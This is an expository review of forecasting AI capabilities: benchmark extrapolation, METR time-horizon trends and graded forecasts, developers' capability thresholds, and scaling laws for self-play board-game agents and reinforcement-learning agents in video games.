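A factor of 1,000 in compute would give about five years of warning if compute grows fourfold per year. That would be very valuable if it held for dangerous abilities. So far the evidence is retrospective and comes from short problems with known answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending the method to longer tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt, but they haven't tested this. They also expect it to become harder to write new problems that have verified solutions but that current models can't solve.

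Both fine-tuning and hints require someone to have identified the ability and built a test for it. Ganguli and colleagues noted that even a model's developer can be unaware of whole areas of competence until a user happens to type something that reveals them. The developer then has no score to extrapolate, however accurately it has predicted the loss.

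## How much warning have outside observers had of new language models?

Most of the forecasts described so far came from people who could train a series of small models with one recipe and then test a larger one. Governments, safety researchers and rival companies usually can't do this. They see finished models from many developers, who use different data, architectures and post-training (the training that follows next-token prediction) and often don't disclose how much compute they used. Outsiders can still look for patterns by comparing the models' scores with public compute figures or release dates.

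### Curves through other people's models

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers used a two-step method like that of Bhagia and colleagues, with an S-shaped curve to predict score from loss. They back-tested the method by setting aside the strongest models, fitting the curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted the scores of the models they had set aside.

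For average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the error was about 6 percentage points over a tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes about 20 months. Single tasks were harder to predict, for the reasons given in the last section. More than half had errors below 10%, but some, especially multiple-choice tasks, had far larger ones. Like most methods of forecasting scores, this one works only with models that have already made some progress. It also requires each model's size and amount of training text, which rules out models such as GPT-4.

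Another difficulty is that developers get different results from the same compute. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational scaling laws", which use the benchmark scores of existing public models instead of new training runs. They found that a few factors account for most of the differences in scores across many benchmarks. Model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those factors, so an observer can estimate each family's efficiency and combine the families in one law.

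Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high a model can score after post-training, given the compute that went into its pretraining. They took scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models and tested another 2,400 themselves. Scores varied widely even among models with the same pretraining compute, so they fitted a curve near the top of the cloud of points instead of through the middle. At each amount of compute, C, the curve gives the score that only 2% of models should exceed:

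q(C) = y₀ + h·σ(a + b·log₁₀ C)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for hints, y₀ is the lowest score, h is the height of the rise, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. Zhang and colleagues call this curve a capability boundary. They estimate that with 10²⁴ operations a model can reach 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics competition questions.

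They checked whether the boundaries last by sorting models by date into four periods, fitting a curve to each period and testing it on the next. If a boundary holds, about 98% of the newer models should score on or below it. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including BIG-Bench Hard, the share stayed within 2 points of that. This check can't detect a boundary that is too high, because the share can't exceed 100%, but a second measure that penalizes such errors was also stable. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models scored above the old boundary. Mathematics was again the main exception among the 2,400 additional models, which were released between April 2024 and March 2026.

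These results are of limited use for forecasting. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already covered, and in their main test they predicted only about three months ahead. A stable boundary therefore shows that newer recipes added little at a given amount of compute, but not how well a model larger than any before it will do. An observer who relied on compute in mid-2024 would also have underestimated how well the next models did at mathematics, one of the abilities that improved most.

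Zhang and colleagues also reduced the six scores to a few underlying factors. Three factors explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute. So an outsider who knows a new model's compute may be able to predict roughly how strong it will be overall, but much less about its particular strengths.

### Trends in calendar time

Observers who know nothing about a model's compute can plot its performance against its release date. The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave people and AI models a set of 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research. The shortest took a skilled person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Using these times as a measure of difficulty, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

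p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

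Progress has since been faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Going from a horizon of 27 hours to one working month, or 167 hours, takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in about nine and a half months, around September 2027. At the older rate of seven months, it would take about 18 months, until mid-2028. Both rates produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so an observer who checks only whether growth is still exponential would miss that the warning time had fallen by about half.

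The length of a model's time horizon is also much less certain than the rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people, correcting it would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate of growth, that would shift the projected date for month-long tasks by more than four months.

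Estimates of a model's time horizon become less certain as fewer of the test tasks are too hard for it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about a year of progress. At the time, only 19 of METR's tasks would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra notes that METR had measured human times for just five of those.

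Each doubling may also not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth may partly reflect progress through a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

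The hardest question is how well the horizon reflects performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons implied by benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations had predicted.

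Part of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. If the companies measure tasks by the time their own experienced staff need, their time horizons will be much shorter for the same ability. But this would not explain why the internal horizon grew more slowly.

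METR's newer tests also show that models do better on tasks with checkable results than on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the time-horizon trend is better evidence of when models will be able to write a large program to a clear specification than of when they will be able to choose a good research project.

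### How dated forecasts turned out

The best check on a forecasting method is a prediction that someone published before the result. For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, participants predicted the best scores that AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
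|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The FrontierMath result is slightly less impressive because OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and people who answered afterward generally gave higher forecasts. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about 7 points too high. The worst error was on Cybench, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. This is worrying because, of the five benchmarks, Cybench is most closely tied to a dangerous ability.

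Forecasters also predicted some real-world effects. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the 2025 participants underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the group's predictions with what happened. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Whether the group predicted coding time horizons accurately depends on which of its curves is used. Measured at an 80% success rate, time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's model, but that forecast was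 not public at the time.

Some other forecasts of time horizons have been too high and others too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls seeing reasonably strong arguments that models might reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. The models did not reach it, although progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

By contrast, the seven-month trend underestimated progress. By METR's account, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 7 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months, roughly the rate among models released in 2024 and 2025, would have raised it to 32 hours. The reported figure of 27 hours is much closer to the faster trend. Kwa and colleagues had expressed low confidence in that trend because it rested on only seven models. Their main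 forecast was that models would reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or as early as the start of 2027 if the faster trend continued. At the current rate, the 2028–2030 range looks too late and the start of 2027 looks somewhat early.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published a forecast in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra decided her forecast was much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. She also thought she should have extrapolated from the previous year alone, which would have given 54 hours.

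Going by the November figure of 27 hours, Cotra's original forecast was very good and the correction was a mistake. But METR had introduced harder tasks in the meantime, so 27 hours on the new set may represent more ability than 27 hours on the old one. Cotra had warned that by the end of the year METR might struggle to create tasks that could measure the best models. An outside forecast can become hard to test if, before the forecast date, the benchmark changes or no longer has tasks difficult enough for the best models.

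These forecasts gave useful notice, often about a year ahead, of roughly how well models would do on benchmarks that already existed. They were less reliable about how fast progress would be. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was higher.

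### Who gets the warning first

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR information that outsiders normally don't see. Mowshowitz reports that this included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores of internal models, interviews with staff and forecasts of a future model's results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

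Outsiders would have struggled to see this change in the trend. Mowshowitz argues that someone with data only on public models could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had made one sudden advance, with its Mythos model, and was otherwise progressing at the same rate as before. Data on the internal models made that explanation hard to defend. A company can therefore notice a change in the trend before it releases the models that would let others see it.

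Even after METR's investigation, the public received much less information than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". Details that help outsiders judge how fast AI is improving may also help competitors improve it faster. METR could still freely share its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, but readers couldn't check most of its reasoning. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

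This matters for safety policies, in which developers promise to test for dangerous abilities and to strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches certain thresholds. A developer that tests too rarely may discover an ability only after the model has had it for some time. Early policies used growth in compute to decide when to test. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests whenever "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold. OpenAI's draft framework of the same year called for them whenever it had doubled. Such a schedule works only if a model doesn't go from safe to dangerous between tests. The developer also has to estimate how much its new training methods add to effective compute, and the shifting boundary for mathematics suggests that this can be difficult.

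A policy can also use a forecast as a trigger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. It applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Because expected progress counts, the company doesn't have to wait for the speedup to happen.

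In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued that, by her reading of METR's findings, Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

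The announcement gave the public some advance warning, but that warning depended on the company's willingness to act on its own forecast. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had reviewed the case about the risk from automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions. METR considered the report's survey of how people used the model weak evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. METR also thought the argument had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. A developer that makes the same mistake in a private forecast could cross a threshold unexpectedly, and outsiders who can't see the forecast would have little chance of correcting it.

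## Do agents that learn board games improve predictably with compute?

Researchers have found that programs that learn board games improve predictably with compute, but only for a few small games. These programs learn by playing against themselves instead of from text that people wrote, which suggests that scaling laws aren't peculiar to models that predict text. Their ability can also be measured by how often they win, so a forecaster could predict it directly instead of working through loss, which is only loosely tied to what a language model can do.

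### How AlphaZero learns

Most work on this question uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and gave it no knowledge of any game except the rules.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the game's result, v. The search then explores continuations from that position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't explored much. The search's visit counts for each move give a second set of move probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's own because the search looks several moves ahead.

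Training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself, using the search to choose the moves for both sides.
2. For each position, it records the search's move probabilities, π, and the final result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. It adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

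The adjustment in the third step reduces this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c·‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the game's result, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those the search produces, and the third keeps the parameters small.

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters, so its first games are nearly random. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network.

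AlphaZero trains on games it plays against itself, so its training data changes whenever the program improves. This makes smooth scaling less likely than it is for a language model, which trains on a fixed body of text. The network might stall because it can no longer learn anything from its own games, or improve suddenly after discovering a new strategy.

### Why a straight line in Elo is a power law

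Researchers usually measure a game program's strength with the Elo system, which chess players also use. It gives each player i a rating, r_i, and predicts the player's expected score against player j:

E_i = 1/(1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. The expected score is 64% for a player rated 100 points higher than the opponent, and 91% for one rated 400 points higher.

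Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, pointed out that some scaling laws had gone unnoticed because ratings are logarithms. Behind each rating is a playing strength, γ, with r = 400·log₁₀ γ. Substituting this into the Elo formula gives

E_i = γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j)

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a game between two players to a lottery in which each player's number of tickets is their playing strength, γ, and a single draw decides the winner. A player with ten times as many tickets as their opponent wins ten games out of eleven, or 91%, which is the expected win rate for a lead of 400 Elo points.

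Now suppose that a program's rating rises by s points each time its training compute, C, grows tenfold. Then log₁₀ γ rises by s/400 each time, so playing strength is proportional to C^a, with a = s/400. The expected score between two such programs is

E_i = 1/(1 + (C_j/C_i)^a)

A straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute means that playing strength is proportional to compute raised to some power a. The expected score between two players then depends only on the ratio of their compute, and a determines how much a given advantage in compute raises the expected score.

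### Hex, and predicting large boards from small ones

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules work on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the size of the network. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

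Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks during training and calculated their ratings from matches between them, with 1,024 games for each pair. Jones set the scale by giving a rating of zero to MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The best AlphaZero networks matched it.

For each board size, Jones then plotted the best rating that any network had reached with a given amount of compute. The curves all had the same shape. They were flat at the level of random play, rose in a straight line as compute grew, and became flat again at perfect play. On the rising part, the rating followed

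Elo = s·log₁₀ C − k·n + c

Here n is the number of rows on the board, and s, k and c are fitted constants that are the same for every board. The slope, s, was about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. Setting Elo to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play, and each added row multiplies that amount by 10^(k/s), or about seven.

Jones also fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict the curves for larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones added more small boards to the fit. Perfect play on a 9×9 board takes 7⁴, or about 2,400, times as much compute as on a 5×5 board, so the method can extrapolate across a large range of compute. Most extrapolations for language models keep the task fixed and enlarge the model, whereas Jones extrapolated from small boards to larger ones. The closest parallel is the use of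 hints, which also relies on easier versions of a task to learn about the hard one.

This test used data that Jones had already collected. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticize earlier work on reinforcement learning, including both of these AlphaZero studies, for not checking the predictions of the fitted laws. That is a little harsh on Jones, who did check them across board sizes. But neither study tested its laws by predicting the strength of a much larger agent before training it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's loss.

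Jones didn't know beforehand whether strength would jump at some point, perhaps when a network learned a key idea or when a board became large enough for such an idea to matter. It didn't, though Jones cautioned that this might be special to Hex and its simple rules. Individual networks can also improve unevenly even when the curve for the best of many networks is smooth. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, made large gains over short stretches of training, followed by plateaus.

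Jones noticed that the results resembled a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute would win two thirds of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of 1, or 400 Elo per order of magnitude. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses this slope as the reference for what independent attempts alone would achieve. The measured slope in Hex is steeper, so extra training helped these networks more than extra independent attempts would have. Its exponent is 500/400, or 1.25, which means that a player with twice the compute wins 70% of the time.

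### Trading training for search

AlphaZero uses compute in training and again whenever it chooses a move. After training, the program will play better if it searches more positions per move, even though its network hasn't changed.

Jones measured how far training compute and search compute can replace each other. All the networks trained with searches of 64 positions per move. Jones tested the networks for the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions, then worked out which combinations of training and search reached the same rating. For each tenfold increase in training compute, the search could be about 15 times smaller, down to a minimum of one position. A developer could therefore reach a given strength by training a network briefly and letting it search for longer, or by training it for longer so that it can move almost at once.

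The trade-off surprised Jones, who had expected compute to be far more effective when spent on search than on training. Search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. But the program has to search again at every move, and it only has to be trained once. Training less can therefore save money if the program will play a few games, but training more is better if it will play millions.

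More search helps only up to a point. In Jones's tests, each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew. Neumann and Gros found a related limit when they gave all their Connect Four agents the same total compute per move. Larger networks need more compute to evaluate each position, so they could examine fewer positions. Ratings rose with network size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend. With a bigger compute budget, ratings followed the trend up to a larger network size.

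Training compute alone is an incomplete guide to when a program will reach a particular level of ability, because using more compute during play can also make it stronger. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, reports that the Go program AlphaGo, which preceded AlphaZero, gained around 200 Elo by running on a cluster of machines. A program that falls short of some threshold on one computer may pass it on a hundred, without any further training for an observer to detect.

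### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros studied two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and they end every turn by rotating a quarter of the board. A player chooses from at most 7 moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, though Pentago games are shorter.

They trained simple networks with layers of 4 to 256 neurons and repeated every configuration six times with different random seeds. The ratings came from matches among 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. In both games, strength followed a power law in the number of parameters, provided the network had trained for long enough, and a power law in training compute, provided the network was the best size for the budget:

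| Relationship | Exponent in Connect Four | Exponent in Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength and model size | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Playing strength and compute | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best model size and compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The last row follows from the other two. If strength is proportional to N^0.88 for a network with N parameters, and to C^0.55 along the curve of best sizes, then the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. Neumann and Gros drew a line with this slope, adjusted only its height, and found that it matched the sizes of their best agents. The exponent lies between the estimates for language models of 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues and 0.50 from Hoffmann and colleagues.

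The compute exponents barely changed when Neumann and Gros averaged the ratings over the six seeds instead of using the best agents. This is reassuring for forecasters, because a developer who trains only one large agent can't count on it being as good as the best of six.

In both games the rise stopped at the largest networks. To find out why, Neumann and Gros had their Connect Four agents play against a solver, a program that calculates the perfect move. The largest agents were within 10 Elo of it, so they had stopped improving because they already played almost perfectly. In Pentago, the largest agents came close to a benchmark player that used a database of perfect moves for the first part of the game. Researchers can measure the limit separately in a solved game, but for a language model they have to estimate the corresponding limit, the floor E, from the same curve they are trying to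 extrapolate.

### How much an advantage in compute is worth

The two studies give different exponents, and the difference is large in practice. The table shows the expected score of a player with more training compute than its opponent, assuming that neither is near perfect play:

| Compute relative to the opponent | Expected score in Hex (a = 1.25) | Expected score in Connect Four (a = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
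| 2 times | 70% | 59% |
| 10 times | 95% | 78% |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 93% |

Gaining 400 Elo takes about 6 times the compute in Hex and about 66 times in Connect Four. Connect Four and Pentago have almost identical scaling exponents, but anyone who applied them to Hex would badly underestimate the effect of extra compute.

Neumann and Gros don't know the reason for the difference. They suggest it could come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width while Neumann and Gros varied only width. They also left most training settings at their default values, and they warn that tuning might change their exponents, as it did for language models. They speculate that whole classes of games could share exponents. Connect Four and Pentago had similar exponents, which is consistent with that, but the two games also shared nearly all their training settings. So far, a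 forecaster needs to measure the exponent for each game and each way of training.

### Predicting strength instead of loss

These laws skip the step from loss to ability, because Elo already measures what people want to know about a game player.

Loss would have been a poor guide to playing strength here. Neumann and Gros created Connect Four positions by playing random moves, used the solver to label them with the true result and the best moves, and tested how well their trained networks matched the labels. As networks grew, the error in the predicted result changed very little, first falling and then rising. The error in the predicted moves fell but stayed far from the minimum. Neither error followed a power law, although playing strength did.

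The test itself may explain some of this. When a player could force a win, the labels counted only the fastest win as correct, so a network was penalized for choosing a slower one that was just as certain. Good players also rarely reach the kind of positions that random moves produce. A later study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), sorted Connect Four positions by how often they came up and again compared the networks' predicted results with a solver's. This time, larger networks had clearly lower errors. So loss can track strength in a game, but only if researchers choose the right positions and have a solver to supply the answers.

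Even when an agent's strength grows smoothly with compute, its results can change suddenly. Suppose an agent follows the Hex law and faces an opponent that never improves. With a tenth of the compute it needs to match that opponent, it would win 5% of games, and with ten times the compute it needs, 95%. People who watched only its matches against a world champion would see it go from losing almost every game to winning almost every game as its compute grew a hundredfold. Those who also rated it against weaker players could see its rating rising in a straight line towards the champion's. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a win rate can't exceed 100%, even in games where strength can keep growing indefinitely.

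### What a rating leaves out

Elo ratings are relative, so they predict results only between players on the same scale. Researchers who forecast that an agent will gain 500 Elo can't tell from this whether it will beat the best human unless that human is rated on that scale too.

Elo also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors if one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. All three would have the same rating, yet every match between them would have a certain winner.

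Both studies checked whether this could have distorted their results. Jones re-rated every Hex agent using only its games against one of the strongest agents. The curves were noisier but had the same form, with a steeper slope of about 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. The new fit also implies that perfect play takes nearly ten times the compute for each added row, instead of seven. For a board ten rows larger, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 25. Neumann and Gros re-rated their Connect Four agents using only games involving versions of the solver weakened to different degrees. The exponent for model size barely changed.

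These checks make it unlikely that the laws are artefacts of the rating system, but they can't show how an agent will fare against opponents unlike any it has met. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to exploit weaknesses in other Go programs such as KataGo, one of the strongest. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, but an observer could not have predicted its weakness from that figure or from its rating.

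### Do the laws hold for Go and chess?

The games in these studies are tiny by the standards of AI research. Jones's implementation reached perfect play on the 9×9 Hex board in under three hours on a single graphics card. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts AlphaZero's main training run for Go at the equivalent of about 41 years on one of Google's AI chips.

Neumann and Gros compared AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with their curve for the best network size, using published estimates of the two models' training compute. Both models fell far below the curve. If the curve held for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have built stronger players with the same compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. The original training curves offer some support for this, since both models kept training long after their progress had slowed, while the best agents in the small games stopped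 well before that point.

But there are good reasons to doubt such a long extrapolation. Go, chess and shogi have larger boards and far more possible positions, and DeepMind used a different type of network. Smaller networks also have an advantage in timed games because they can search more positions per move. The result also depends on which game the curve is based on. A curve based on Oware, where the largest agents did worse than smaller ones, also put DeepMind's models below the best size, but by much less.

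No one appears to have since fitted such laws to agents that learn full-size Go or chess by self-play. Zheng and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite only two studies of how AlphaZero's strength scales, one by Jones and one by Neumann and Gros. Fogelson and colleagues list the same three games (Hex, Connect Four and Pentago), plus a study of historical chess and Go programs that used a mixture of methods. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) warns that the trends in Connect Four and Pentago may not carry over to chess and Go.

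Other work on chess and Go shows that scale matters, but it doesn't provide a law for self-play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained networks to play chess without search and found that larger ones played better if they had enough data. Its largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. However, these networks learned by imitating Stockfish, so their training was closer to a language model's than to AlphaZero's. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) used self-play, and its larger networks reached higher ratings but soon stopped improving, so extrapolating from network size alone would have overestimated their strength. The same type of network became stronger when the researchers trained it on KataGo's games, so the limit wasn't its capacity.

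Changes in method have also had effects as large as those of compute. Wu's KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with about 1.4 GPU-years of training instead of 74. Both ended with networks of the same size. Some of the improvements were specific to Go, such as training the network to predict which player would own each point on the board, while others were general, such as searching deeply on only some of the moves so that the program could play more games. A law fitted to ELF's method would have overestimated the compute needed for that level of play by a factor of about 50. If developers' compute grew fourfold a year, the forecast would be nearly three years late.

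Chess programs have also improved through changes in design and training. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, a network designed around the geometry of the chessboard. The program played over 100 Elo stronger with it than with an older network of about the same size. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) attributes the progress across its five training campaigns to changes in architecture, data generation and efficiency.

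The compute required probably explains part of the gap in the research. As Monroe and colleagues note, generating training games typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position, and a scaling study needs many agents of different sizes, preferably with several seeds for each. Full-size Go and chess also have no perfect player to show where the curve must end. In chess, strong players draw so often that differences in their ratings shrink, as Silver and colleagues observed. If a curve for chess began to flatten, researchers would struggle to tell whether the training method had stalled, the agents were approaching perfect play, or draws were hiding further progress.

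## Do reinforcement-learning agents in video games follow scaling laws?

In some respects they do. In two video games, researchers have forecast agents' relative strength at up to 100 times the compute. The agents' actual scores are much harder to forecast. Most video games used in reinforcement learning (RL) research have a single player, so there are no matches from which to calculate a rating. Researchers usually measure mean episode return, the average total reward an agent collects in one run of the game. This average depends on how the game's designers chose to award points.

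*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) illustrates the problem with StarPilot, a simple shooting game. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more if it survives to the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but only slightly more skill to average 15 or 20. The average score therefore rises unevenly with compute, and a forecaster who extrapolated from one part of the curve could be badly wrong about the next.

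### Measuring performance in compute

Hilton and colleagues replaced return with a measure they call intrinsic performance. They trained a family of models that differed only in size and recorded how much compute each needed to reach a given return. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute any model in the family needs to reach the same return. Suppose the most efficient model in the family takes 10¹⁵ operations to average 15 points in StarPilot. Every agent that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, including one that took 10¹⁶ operations.

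They tested this measure on three games from a collection called Procgen, on a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and on a toy task in which the agent labels handwritten digits from a dataset called MNIST. After an initial period of training, intrinsic performance, I, followed the same kind of law everywhere:

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^(α_N) + (S₀/S)^(α_S)

N is the number of parameters and S is the number of interactions, or steps the agent takes in the game. The other symbols are fitted constants. The law has the same structure as the formula Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models, with interactions in place of text.

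The drawback is that a developer who spends compute C as efficiently as possible gets an intrinsic performance of exactly C, by definition. The developer can therefore predict that ten times the compute will give ten times the intrinsic performance, but not how well the agent will then play. Hilton and colleagues say they can't extrapolate to unseen levels of performance unless the game has some other measure that rises smoothly.

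The law is still useful for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more experience. Training compute C is proportional to N × S, and the best model size is proportional to C^(α_S/(α_N + α_S)). The law also predicts how quickly a larger model would reach a return that smaller ones have already achieved. In StarPilot, an infinitely wide network should need about half as many interactions as the largest trained model to match that model's final performance.

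The exponent for the best model size was between 0.40 and 0.65 in the Procgen games, about 0.76 in Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 in the digit task. The overall range includes both of the well-known estimates for language models, 0.50 and 0.73. Hilton and colleagues say careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere, but they consider their results inconclusive. They didn't do a separate training run for each compute budget, a shortcut that can distort such exponents.

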